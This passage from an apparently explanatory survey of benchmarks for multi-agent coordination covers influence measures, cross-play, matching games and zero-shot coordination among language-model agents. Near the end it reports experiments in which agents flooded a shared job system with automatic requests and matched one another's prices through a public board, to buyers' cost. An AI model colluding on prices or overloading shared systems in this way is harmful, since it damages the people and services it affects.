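*I*( *Aⁱₜ* ; *Aʲₜ* | *Oⁱₜ*, *Oʲₜ* )

**Directed influence** asks whether *i*'s past helps predict *j*'s next action, beyond *j*'s own past, averaged over the *T* steps of the game:

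(1/*T*) Σₜ *I*( *τⁱₜ₋₁* ; *Aʲₜ* | *τʲₜ₋₁* )

Tessera and colleagues divide each result by the uncertainty that remains about *j*'s action under the same conditions, which gives a score from 0 to 1. In one small game, a speaker knows the goal but can't move, while a listener can move but learns the goal only through the speaker's messages. Directed influence in this game exceeded 0.15, so one agent's past accounted for over 15 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about the other's actions.

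Estimates from limited data are often above zero even when there is no link, so the researchers shuffle each agent's actions within each episode and recalculate. They count a link only if the original value is higher than the average shuffled value.

A positive estimate of private information flow can suggest that the agents' knowledge and actions are related, but it doesn't prove that information passed between them. Agent *j* can act only on its own observations and memory. If the calculation fully accounted for these, *i*'s knowledge could add nothing, and the result would be zero unless the agents shared a hidden source of randomness. Without such a source, a positive estimate means that the calculation captured *j*'s knowledge imperfectly. Shuffling does not correct this, because it also breaks the connection between an agent's actions and its own observations.

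### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues applied the tests to 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each one.

| Suite | What the agents do | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | move to landmarks or pass messages | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
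| SMAX, original maps | fight SMAC-style battles | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | fight battles with random teams and starts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | control different parts of one robot | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | play the two-player card game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | cook in fully visible kitchens | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | cook with limited sight and hidden recipes | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
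| **All** | | **37** | **16 (43%)** | **26 (70%)** | **24 (65%)** | **30 (81%)** |

Agents used their history to some extent in all 37 scenarios, but memory reliably raised the score in only 16. In the other 21, agents that reacted only to the present did about as well or better. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario passed all four tests.

The differences between suites often follow from the design of the games. In MaBrax, an agent that controls a leg can usually choose well from the current angles and speeds of its joints, so memory adds little. In the 2025 experiments, even blind agents made some progress on several of these robots. Private information flow was much more common in OvercookedV2 than in the original, as expected, because its designers hid the recipe from some of the cooks. Private information flow appeared in two-thirds of both the old and new battle maps, so the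 SMACv2-style redesign made no visible difference on this measure. However, three new maps are too few for a firm comparison.

Hanabi passed only one test, but it clearly involves coordination, since trained agents do much worse with unfamiliar partners. Its players take turns, so there is little same-moment coupling to detect. The lack of a memory advantage may also be due to the training methods, which made little use of memory in this game.

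The audit's main limit is that it describes what agents did after training with two common methods, not what the games could demand of other agents. As Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, a stronger or weaker method could produce different results in the same game. If memory doesn't raise the score, the game may not reward it, or the agents may not have learned to use it. Conversely, agents may influence each other in a game they could have won without doing so.

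The three link tests are also easy to pass. A scenario passes if any agent's result beats the average shuffled value under any of up to four training set-ups, and pure noise would beat that average about half the time. The totals of 65 to 81 per cent may therefore be too high, and a failure to find a link is more informative than a pass.

### The same idea with language models

Riedl (2025) applied related measures to language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all corrected the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they had to react differently from one another.

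Riedl added a more careful shuffle, which shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another. This keeps each agent's own pattern of behaviour but breaks its alignment with the others, so similar habits are less likely to be mistaken for coordination. Short games make the estimates too high, so Riedl also sorted the guesses into two categories and applied a small-sample correction.

The agents' behaviour was linked even when they had only the rules of the game. They worked together towards the target in a stable way only when the prompt gave each a persona and told it to think about what the others might do. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that complementary behaviour and alignment with the group's goal predicted success only in combination. So a designer who finds a link between agents still has to check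 whether it improves the score.

### Unfamiliar states in Overcooked

An agent's score may drop in cross-play because the new partner led it into a situation it had never met in training. Researchers often read such a drop as a failure to coordinate, so poor scores with new partners can be as misleading as high scores with familiar ones.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, one for each animal, so the bulb that lights up always shows Bob which animal it is. The players need no convention, because a Bob who knows what every bulb means can play with any Alice. But pairs trained together used only a few buttons, and Bob failed when a new Alice pressed others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every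 partner.

To find out whether the same thing happened in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents, each with copies of itself. They then trained another ten in the same way, but mixed unfamiliar states into their training:

1. They had every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth state of the game.
2. They continued training each agent with copies of itself, starting each episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
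3. They repeated both steps ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as before.

No agent trained with a different agent, so no two could develop a convention by practising together. The table shows the agents' average scores when paired with copies of themselves and with the other agents in their group of ten.

| Kitchen | Standard: copies | Standard: others | Mixed states: copies | Mixed states: others | Share of gap removed |
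|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 | no gap to remove |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 | no gap to remove |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 | 58% |

In two kitchens, agents already scored almost as well with other agents as with copies of themselves. In the other three, mixing in unfamiliar states removed between 40 and 87 per cent of the gap between those scores, and no pairing still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed, which fits Forced Coordination better than the other two kitchens, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remained. The remaining gaps are partly due to higher scores with copies. In all three kitchens, scores with other agents rose to at least 86 per cent of what standard agents had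 scored with copies.

The experiment is good evidence that unfamiliar states caused much of the failure. It does not show that the new agents could work with any stranger, because the saved states came from the same agents they later met in the test. Learning from a shared pool of states may also have made their habits more alike.

The redesign, OvercookedV2, makes agents depend on what others know. Each agent sees only nearby squares, the recipe changes at random, and only agents near a display can read it. Designers can also randomise the starting positions. Three new types of kitchen, each with a simple and a larger version, require different ways of sharing the recipe:

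- **Grounded coordination:** an agent can pay to press a button that shows its partner the recipe.
- **Test-time protocols:** agents have no such button, but they see whether each delivery was correct and can use this to agree on signals during play.
- **Demo cook:** an agent has to work out the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

The researchers then repeated the experiment in the new kitchens.

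| Kitchen | Standard: score with others | Standard: gap | Mixed states: score with others | Mixed states: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | 210 | −17 | 176 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | 175 | −16 | 183 |
| Test-time protocols, simple | −81 | 220 | −55 | 230 |
| Test-time protocols, wide | −30 | 220 | −12 | 142 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 138 | 112 | 54 |
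| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 140 | 60 | 138 |

Scores can be negative because a wrong delivery can lose 20 points. In four of the six kitchens, mixing in unfamiliar states left the gap roughly as large as before. In the wide test-time kitchen, the gap narrowed, but mostly because agents did worse with copies of themselves. In the simple demo kitchen, however, the method removed about 60 per cent of the gap, as much as in some of the original kitchens, so much of the difficulty there still came from unfamiliar states. Two training methods designed for new partners also did poorly across the six kitchens. Researchers now use these kitchens to test coding agents too, as in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026).

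### A procedure before release

A designer can combine these checks into one procedure:

1. **Work out who needs what from whom.** The rules alone may settle this. Suppose one agent sees a random bit *X*₁, another sees *X*₂, and the right action *Y* is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Then *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = 0 and *I*(*X*₂; *Y* | *X*₁) = 1 bit, so neither agent can do better than guess without the other's bit. If the second value were zero, the agent that sees *X*₁ could choose without help.
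2. **Run fixed sequences and blind agents.** Test them on many new episodes. For a language model, keep the rules in the prompt but replace its observations with blanks. If a normal team averages 80 points and a blind team 72, only the last 8 points are evidence that the agents respond to anything they see. Randomising starting positions, goals or roles should widen the difference.
3. **Remove memory.** Compare trained agents with and without it. For a language model, delete the earlier turns and any private notes, and keep the current observation. If scores hold up, the designer should not describe the game as a test of reasoning from past events.
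4. **Cut the links between agents.** Block messages, hide teammates' actions, or substitute messages from another episode, one change at a time. If the game depends on that link, the score should fall. This is stronger evidence than mutual information because the designer directly changes what an agent receives. If the score doesn't fall, look for leaks, such as lists of legal actions or error messages.
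5. **Measure the links in normal play.** Calculate directed influence and same-moment coupling, and compare them with time-shifted records. Use the results to describe how agents coordinate, not to decide whether the game requires it.
6. **Swap partners.** Pair agents that were developed separately. If scores drop, train agents from states that other pairs reached, or give language models practice from such states, and test again with partners whose play did not supply them. If most of the drop disappears, the game mainly tests how agents handle unfamiliar situations.
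7. **Repeat with stronger and different agents.** A weak blind agent may fail where a better one would find a winning routine. After each change to the rules, rerun the earlier checks, then search for degenerate strategies, which are ways of scoring well within the rules without the coordination the game is meant to test.

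## Games without communication: when agents must pick the same answer

The simplest coordination game has one move, no messages and no history. Two agents separately receive the same question, such as "name a city" or "choose one of these ten words", and score if their answers match. Most of the checks in the previous section don't apply, since there are no messages to block and no memory to remove. The designer still has to find out whether the agents matched because they thought about each other or because they tend to give the same answer anyway.

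### The match rate

Suppose each agent chooses option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the other. Both choose option 1 with probability *p*₁ × *p*₁, both choose option 2 with probability *p*₂ × *p*₂, and so on. Only one of these can happen at a time, so the chance of a match is their sum:

*M* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₙ*²

If two agents each choose among ten equally likely options, they match with probability *M* = 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If both instead favor the same option with probability 0.7 and choose each of the other nine with probability 1/30, then *M* = 0.7² + 9 × (1/30)² = 0.50. The second pair matches half the time, even though neither agent considers what its partner will choose.

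If the agents have different habits, *p* and *q*, the chance of a match is the sum of *pᵢqᵢ*. Strong habits can then make them match less often than if they guessed at random. For example, if one agent gives option 1 a probability of 0.7 and its partner gives option 2 the same probability, with the rest spread evenly as before, they match less than 6 per cent of the time. A high match rate between copies of one model therefore does not measure how well that model would match a person or a different model.

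To estimate the match rate from a sample of *N* answers, researchers count how many times each distinct answer occurs, *m*, and add up *m*(*m* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)) over the distinct answers. Subtracting 1 stops an answer from being paired with itself. Without that correction, 50 people who all gave different answers would appear to match 2 per cent of the time.

The same sum gives an independence baseline for games that a fixed pair plays repeatedly. If both agents choose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, they should match by chance in 0.49 + 0.09 = 58 per cent of rounds. A pair that matches in 90 per cent has linked its choices, perhaps through a shared cue. The designer has to calculate the baseline separately for each question. If two agents always answer "red" to one question and "blue" to another, pooling the questions makes each agent seem to choose at random, so their perfect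 matching looks like coordination.

### Picking and coordinating

In a single round without messages, the only link between two agents' choices is what the agents bring to the game, so coordination can show up only as a change in what they choose. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, set up the comparison that researchers still use, between people who simply picked an answer and people who tried to give the same answer as a partner. The first group shows how often people match without trying to, and the difference between the groups shows the effect of trying.

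Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways people might match. With primary salience, both give the first answer that comes to mind. With secondary salience, each gives the answer they expect to come to the other's mind. With Schelling salience, they look for a rule that singles out one answer, whether or not that answer would have come to mind first. The picking group can rely only on primary salience, while people who were trying to match also used the other two.

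*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version of this test and added a third instruction, to give a different answer from the partner's. The 12 open questions asked for things such as a city, a disease or a positive number. Each of 301 people in the United States followed one of the three instructions throughout and could earn a one-dollar bonus. In November 2025, sixteen models answered every question 50 times under each instruction, so the newest are now more than a year old.

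The table gives match rates in per cent. In the last column, a lower figure is better.

| Pair | Pick any answer | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of a model, average | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models, average | 36 | 52 | 8 |
| Copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 89 | 79 | 26 |
| Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 85 | 12 |

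When both were trying to match, copies of a model did so 41 percentage points more often than people. But the copies were already 44 points ahead when neither group was trying. A benchmark that reported only the middle column would rank Gemma 3 27B first of the 16 models, although its copies matched just as often when told to give different answers.

The gain from trying also looks smaller for copies, at 14 points, than for people, at 17. That comparison is biased against the models in two ways. Copies already match 58 per cent of the time without trying, so they have less room to improve. The prompts also told the models to "think thoroughly" when matching or differing but not when picking. Ballestero and colleagues later added the phrase to the picking prompt for the 14 models still available, and the copies' match rate fell from 57 to 45 per cent. Those 14 models average 73 per cent when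 trying to match, so their gain is about 28 points when both prompts include the phrase and 16 when only the matching prompt does. A picking prompt should therefore differ from the matching prompt only in the goal.

Subtracting one rate from the other can also miss coordination, because agents may drop a habitual answer for one they think is easier to agree on. When the models picked any positive number, 1 was their fourth most common answer, at 5.8 per cent of responses. When they tried to match, it rose to 78.8 per cent. The letter "e" went from fifth most common to about half of all responses. The models had switched from habitual answers to ones that stand out for a reason, since 1 is the first positive number and "e" is the most common letter in English text. Claude Sonnet 4 may have made similar switches and still matched less often than before, so a designer should look at the answers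 as well as the rate.

### When the options come from a list

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions with a fixed list of answers. The human results came from experiments by Bardsley and colleagues (2010). About 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered 14 questions in each city, under three instructions: pick an answer, guess what someone else picked, or coordinate with a partner.

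One question offered Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. The most common answer was Jaguar among pickers, who chose for themselves, Ferrari among guessers, who predicted what others would pick, and Ford among coordinators, who tried to match each other. The coordinators seem to have looked for the odd one out, even though few people would pick it for themselves or expect others to. A test without the guessers would show that coordinators answered differently from pickers, but not that they had done more than predict each other's taste.

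Aharon and colleagues ran each question 90 times per model, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. They multiplied the match rate by the number of options, so that random guessing scores 1 however many options there are. The maximum score still equals the number of options, and a match rate of 0.50 scores 2 with four options but 5 with ten.

When picking, the seven open-weight models in the main comparison gave matching answers more often than people did. Their lead shrank when they had to guess or coordinate. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose options that were central in some way while people used a wider range of cues. Five of the seven models date from 2024, so newer models may not show the same gap.

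Raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning setting did not close the gap. The model often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option on the list, which works only if the partner sees the list in the same order. Designers can rule out this strategy by shuffling the list separately for each agent or, as Ballestero and colleagues did, by asking open questions.

Only one of three changes to the prompt helped much. Asking for the option most salient to humans made little difference, as did listing the principles that make an option stand out. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better in both sets of questions. They evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not use it without this instruction. However, the successful prompt told them what kind of cue to look for, which the human participants had to work out for themselves.

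Aharon and colleagues also tested matching when players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table, two players on a 9 × 9 board each assign every disk to themselves or to the other. If they agree on a disk, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of that value. Two players who toss coins agree half the time, so together they average 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 of a disk's value, compared with 1 if they always agree. The researchers paired GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B with recorded human choices. Both models averaged about 28.5 points, but the human side earned 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger. The larger model claimed fewer disks that its partner had also claimed, a difference that the models' own scores would not have shown.

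### Copies that know they are copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their counterparts were running the same model, then had them play one-shot games without messages. The two-player games had two to ten actions, and the whole study comprised about 53,000 runs. Each copy stated its probability of taking each action, and the researchers calculated the pair's expected payoff from those probabilities.

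They placed that payoff, *a*, on a scale set by three reference points: *N*, the payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium; *O*, the best joint payoff; and *W*, the worst joint payoff.

*s* = (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) if it is lower

A score of 1 is therefore the best possible outcome, 0 is the Nash level and −1 is the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds, including pure coordination, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game and the battle of the sexes. Most of the 11 open-weight models made smaller gains that varied with the game, and larger models did not reliably do better. Adding actions made little difference.

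Two models can beat the Nash level out of habit, so beating it is limited evidence of coordination. In a matching game with ten equally good options, the Nash level is a match rate of 0.10. The habitual pair from the start of this section, which matches half the time, would score (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44. To show that a model reasoned about its partner, the researchers would also need to know what it picks when there is no reward for matching.

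The design also does not show that knowing about the copy helped, because every model received that information. Ballestero and colleagues did vary what models were told. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy, rather than just another language model, raised its match rate by 1.7 percentage points when it had to match and lowered it by 2.0 points when it had to differ. Both effects were in the helpful direction, but they were tiny compared with the differences between models.

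Results were much weaker in games between two teams of two or three agents. In the team version of the coordination game, two models tied for the best score with two actions, at 0.13. One of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12 with three actions. Some decline is expected because more agents have to coordinate. If each agent picks the favoured action with probability 0.7, as in the earlier example, six agents all agree only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two. The rules also differ, because the team game rewards teams for dividing their members between the actions in similar proportions. The two hosted models, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not play the team games because of the cost, so the results do not show whether the strongest models struggle in groups.

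### When agents must differ

In theory, differing is far easier than matching. An agent that chooses evenly at random among *n* options has a 1/*n* chance of matching any partner and a (*n* − 1)/*n* chance of differing. With ten options, those chances are 10 per cent and 90 per cent. A habit that raises the match rate to 50 per cent also lowers the chance of differing to 50 per cent.

This explains the last column of the table above. People who tried to differ gave the same answer only 4 per cent of the time, while copies of a model did so 27 per cent of the time. The models' written reasoning usually included the idea of choosing something obscure, but copies often chose the same obscure thing. Out of 50 responses to a question, people gave about 30 different answers on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 18 and GPT-4o gave 7.

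The models could produce other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had 14 of them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies of the same model matched 12 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when they simply tried to differ. Choosing uniformly from a list of 100 would give 1 per cent, so the models were still poor at choosing randomly. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped copies to differ but made them worse at matching. Pairing different models had the same two effects.

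Labels can let copies of a model choose different actions without any randomness. In the anti-coordination games of Sinishaw and colleagues, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst result, because their copies kept choosing the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. With equal payoffs, two agents that choose with the same probabilities can score at most 0, the Nash level, so something must have distinguished Luna's copies, probably the labels Player 1 and Player 2. A designer should decide whether to provide such labels, because they change the task from choosing at random to working out a division of roles. Like signals between unfamiliar partners, labels help only if both sides interpret them the same way.

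When agents choose alike, the overall result can be worse even if each agent's choice is sensible. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different documents, 73 per cent of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69 per cent if both study the same ones and so repeat each other's mistakes.

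Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a named line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop". Two agents drawn at random from that group would share that name 35 per cent of the time (18 × 17 ÷ (30 × 29)), even though the number of possible names was practically unlimited. That would be an impressive score in a matching game, but nobody had asked these agents to match, and they needed separate names.

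In other cases, agents converged on whole strategies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents settled on the same plan and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In a pricing game, agents selling goods used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, even after the researchers had removed every direct channel, and so benefited at the buyers' expense.

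These are selected incidents, not measured rates, and Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on the same model. The table's match rates for different models support that expectation, though 8 per cent is still twice the human figure. Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common practices, but communication alone may not be enough. When agents in a group that could communicate were told to work together and each create something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Those working on similar projects then ran into similar failures.

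## Choosing the partners: copies, strangers and held-out groups

In the one-move games above, copies of a model matched each other more often than two different models did, even when the aim was to differ. The choice of partner matters just as much in games with signals, roles and many moves. The same agent can look almost perfect with one partner and do worse with another than if it had done nothing, so a designer has to choose partners that fit the conclusion the score is meant to support.

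| Partner | What a good score suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A copy | the agent's play in one role fits its play in the other | whether anyone else could follow its habits |
| A separate run of the same system | the system arrives at compatible play each time | whether that play is peculiar to the system |
| A different model | the play does not depend on one developer's model | whether it relies on what language models have in common |
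| A fixed scripted partner | the agent can fit in with one known way of playing | whether it can fit in with others |
| People | the agent can work with those people | whether it can work with people of another background or skill |

For a trained agent, a separate run means training again from a different random start. For a language model that writes a program to play the game, it means writing a new program from scratch. A model that picks each move during play has no training run or program to redo, so two instances with the same prompt count as copies here. Mixed teams, such as those that Tessera and colleagues ran in ALEM, belong in the third row.

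*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show why copies are not enough as partners. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained with itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Two agents from separate runs have probably settled on different levers, and if each of the nine is equally likely, they average 1/9, or about 0.11. An agent that chooses the tenth lever scores 0.1 less in self-play but gets 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way. The paper's method, other-play, finds this solution by shuffling the labels each agent sees during training, so a habit such as "always lever 3" stops working.

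That paper introduced zero-shot coordination as a research problem. Developers may agree beforehand on a general method for producing agents, but not on how to play a particular game. These two kinds of agreement are hard to separate. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed that other-play can leave several equally good but incompatible solutions. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they had formalised it. But the test was meant to exclude arbitrary tie-breaks, so they concluded that the formal problem does not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. For the same reason, separate runs of one system may coordinate well only because they share an arbitrary feature of the method.

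### Cross-play with the roles swapped

If a game has two different roles, each agent has to play both. Let *πᵢ*¹ be agent *i*'s policy in the first role and *πᵢ*² its policy in the second, and let *J* be the expected total reward. The cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* is

*J*(*i*, *j*) = ½ E[ *J*(*πᵢ*¹, *πⱼ*²) + *J*(*πⱼ*¹, *πᵢ*²) ]

The average E covers differences between one run and the next. An agent's self-play score is *J*(*i*, *i*), and the gap between self-play and cross-play is

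½ [ *J*(*i*, *i*) + *J*(*j*, *j*) ] − *J*(*i*, *j*)

A large gap means that the agents score higher with copies of themselves than with each other. A small gap can mean that they play well together or that they play badly with everyone, so the gap needs to be reported alongside the scores.

### Cat and Dog

The Cat and Dog game comes from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). The light-bulb example in the section on checking games is based on it, but here Alice has only one bulb to signal with. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, on her side of a wall, and Bob cannot see it. Alice moves first, and Bob moves next unless Alice has ended the game.

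| Alice's move | Bob's reply | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| bail out | none | 1 |
| remove the wall, at a cost of 5 | name the animal he now sees, for 10 | 5 |
| leave the light off or turn it on, for free | guess right | 10 |
| leave the light off or turn it on, for free | guess wrong | −10 |
| leave the light off or turn it on, for free | bail out | 0.5 |

"On" could mean cat or dog, and either convention earns 10 every time if both players use it. Suppose their conventions match with probability *q*. Signalling and then guessing earns, on average,

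10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

If the players have no idea which convention the other uses, *q* is one half and the average is 0, which is worse than bailing out at once. Removing the wall always earns 5, so signalling is better only if 20*q* − 10 > 5, or *q* > 0.75. By Bob's turn, the only alternative to guessing is to bail out for 0.5, so he should guess if *q* is above 0.525.

Wide agreement is not always enough. If a share *s* of agents use "on" for cat and the rest use it for dog, two agents picked at random match with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². With 80 per cent agreement that is 0.68, and signalling averages 3.6. Only when about 85 per cent agree does a random pair do better by signalling than by removing the wall. (An Alice who knew the majority's convention could adopt it, and would need only 75 per cent.)

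The game also shows why testers have to swap roles. Suppose one agent signals as Alice and guesses as Bob, always using "on" for cat. A second, more cautious agent removes the wall as Alice and bails out as Bob when it sees only a light. With the cautious agent as Alice, the pair scores 5. With the roles reversed it scores only 0.5, which a tester who used just the first arrangement would miss. The cross-play score is the average of the two, 2.75. The self-play scores are 10 and 5, which average 7.5, so the gap is 4.75.

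Removing the wall gives Bob what Hu and colleagues call grounded information, which is true whatever the partner's habits. In their training method, off-belief learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they had been random but expects competent play from then on. A light then gives Bob no information, so Alice learns to remove the wall. In principle, the method leads to one solution, so separate runs should agree. In Hanabi, agents trained this way averaged 20.92 out of 25 without conventions. Repeating the procedure, with each new agent interpreting moves as if the previous one had made them, reintroduces some conventions in a controlled way.

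### Language models in nine small games

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Cat and Dog and eight other small games. Two are repeated versions of Cat and Dog, and two are versions of a tiny card game with one signal. In another two, players try to pick the same lever or the same cell in a grid. The lever game is repeated, and each player sees the levers in a different order. The last two are about taking turns. In one, agents enter a narrow tunnel from opposite ends, and in the other, they cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn.

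The researchers used two kinds of agent. A text agent receives the rules and the history so far and chooses its next move. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that plays both roles. In the prompts, the researchers explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score with independently developed partners.

The table gives the code agents' average scores in Cat and Dog. Removing the wall would have earned 5 in every column.

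| Model that wrote the program | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

In self-play, all five models look close to perfect. Across separate runs, Gemini and GPT-5.2 kept choosing the same convention, while the other three did not. Even a steady convention fails when a model is paired with a different one. Each figure in the middle column comes from only three pairs of programs, so the order of the bottom three models could easily be luck.

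The gap was just as clear in the repeated version, where programs averaged 96 with themselves, 76 with another program by the same model and 25 with programs by other models. In the bridge game, the gap was misleading. Programs averaged −185 with themselves and −86 with a program from another run of the same model, because some of them could not get across even with a copy.

Text agents did not reliably coordinate even with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed outright in 4 to 53 per cent of episodes in seven of the nine games, and in no more than 2 per cent in the tunnel and lever games. Grok's 53 per cent was in Cat and Dog, where a score of zero or less counts as failure. In one failed episode between different models, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then picked "on" for cat because it was the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing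 Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention and never considered bailing out.

Some models turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution, which is to remove the wall as Alice and to bail out as Bob if there is only a light. Larger and newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11 per cent of trials, compared with about 75 per cent for the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's rate of removing the wall from 0 to 74 per cent, but it lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini, which more often wrongly concluded that a convention already existed.

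### Sensitivity to wording

Hayler and colleagues found that renaming the moves changed how models played, though it should have made no difference because the payoffs stayed the same. When they replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also became more likely to bail out as Alice, and a German translation of the rules strengthened that tendency.

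Code agents also depended on wording, because they often built conventions from the alphabetical or numerical order of the labels. This worked very well in one version of the tiny card game, which has two equally good conventions, like Cat and Dog, but labels whose natural order picks out one of them. Programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10 there, more than the 8 that the safe option guarantees. Cat and Dog has two natural orders. A program can pair "cat" with "on" if it assumes, as some models did, that "on" comes before "off" alphabetically, or it can pair "cat" with "off" because off is 0 and on is 1. In German, the alphabetical order of the animals is reversed, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

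A meaningful label can also draw players away from the higher payoff. In another game, one lever paid 1.01, and a big red arrow pointed to a different lever that paid slightly less. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs, though either rule would work if every player used it.

Telling text agents that they were playing an identical copy made them do worse, although it should have helped, since a copy is the one partner with which a private convention is safe. GPT-5.2 almost stopped removing the wall, which it did in about 5 per cent of trials, and turned the light on for both animals instead. A designer should therefore run a game under several equivalent wordings, and sometimes give the two partners different ones, because a score that holds up only when both agents read the same English text depends partly on the wording.

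### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short set of principles. These were to avoid any signalling convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one, and any assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. Developers could agree on these principles in advance because they don't mention a particular game.

The principles had a large effect in Cat and Dog. Text agents given them always removed the wall, and the average score for code agents paired across models rose from −0.5 to 4.5. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. When four models were given worked examples from other games instead of the principles, some pairings still averaged −1. With the principles, all sixteen pairings averaged exactly 5, though these averages cover only five games each. The principles did little for code agents outside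 Cat and Dog and the red-arrow game.

The same principles made agents too cautious when a convention was worth building. In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog, removing the wall every time earns 50. If the agents instead guess in the first round and both see the result, they can use what they learn in the other nine. They earn 100 if the first guess is right and 80 if it is wrong, or 90 on average. Without the principles, copies of Grok averaged 96 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With them, both scored 50. Their failure rates also fell to zero, so this drop in score would have looked like an improvement if only failures had been reported.

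On the bridge, copies of Grok began to wait for each other, and their failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. But their average score improved from −150 to −16, because waiting loses one point a turn and a collapse loses 1,000. Whether caution is a fault depends on the penalties the designer sets.

### Coding agents that test and revise

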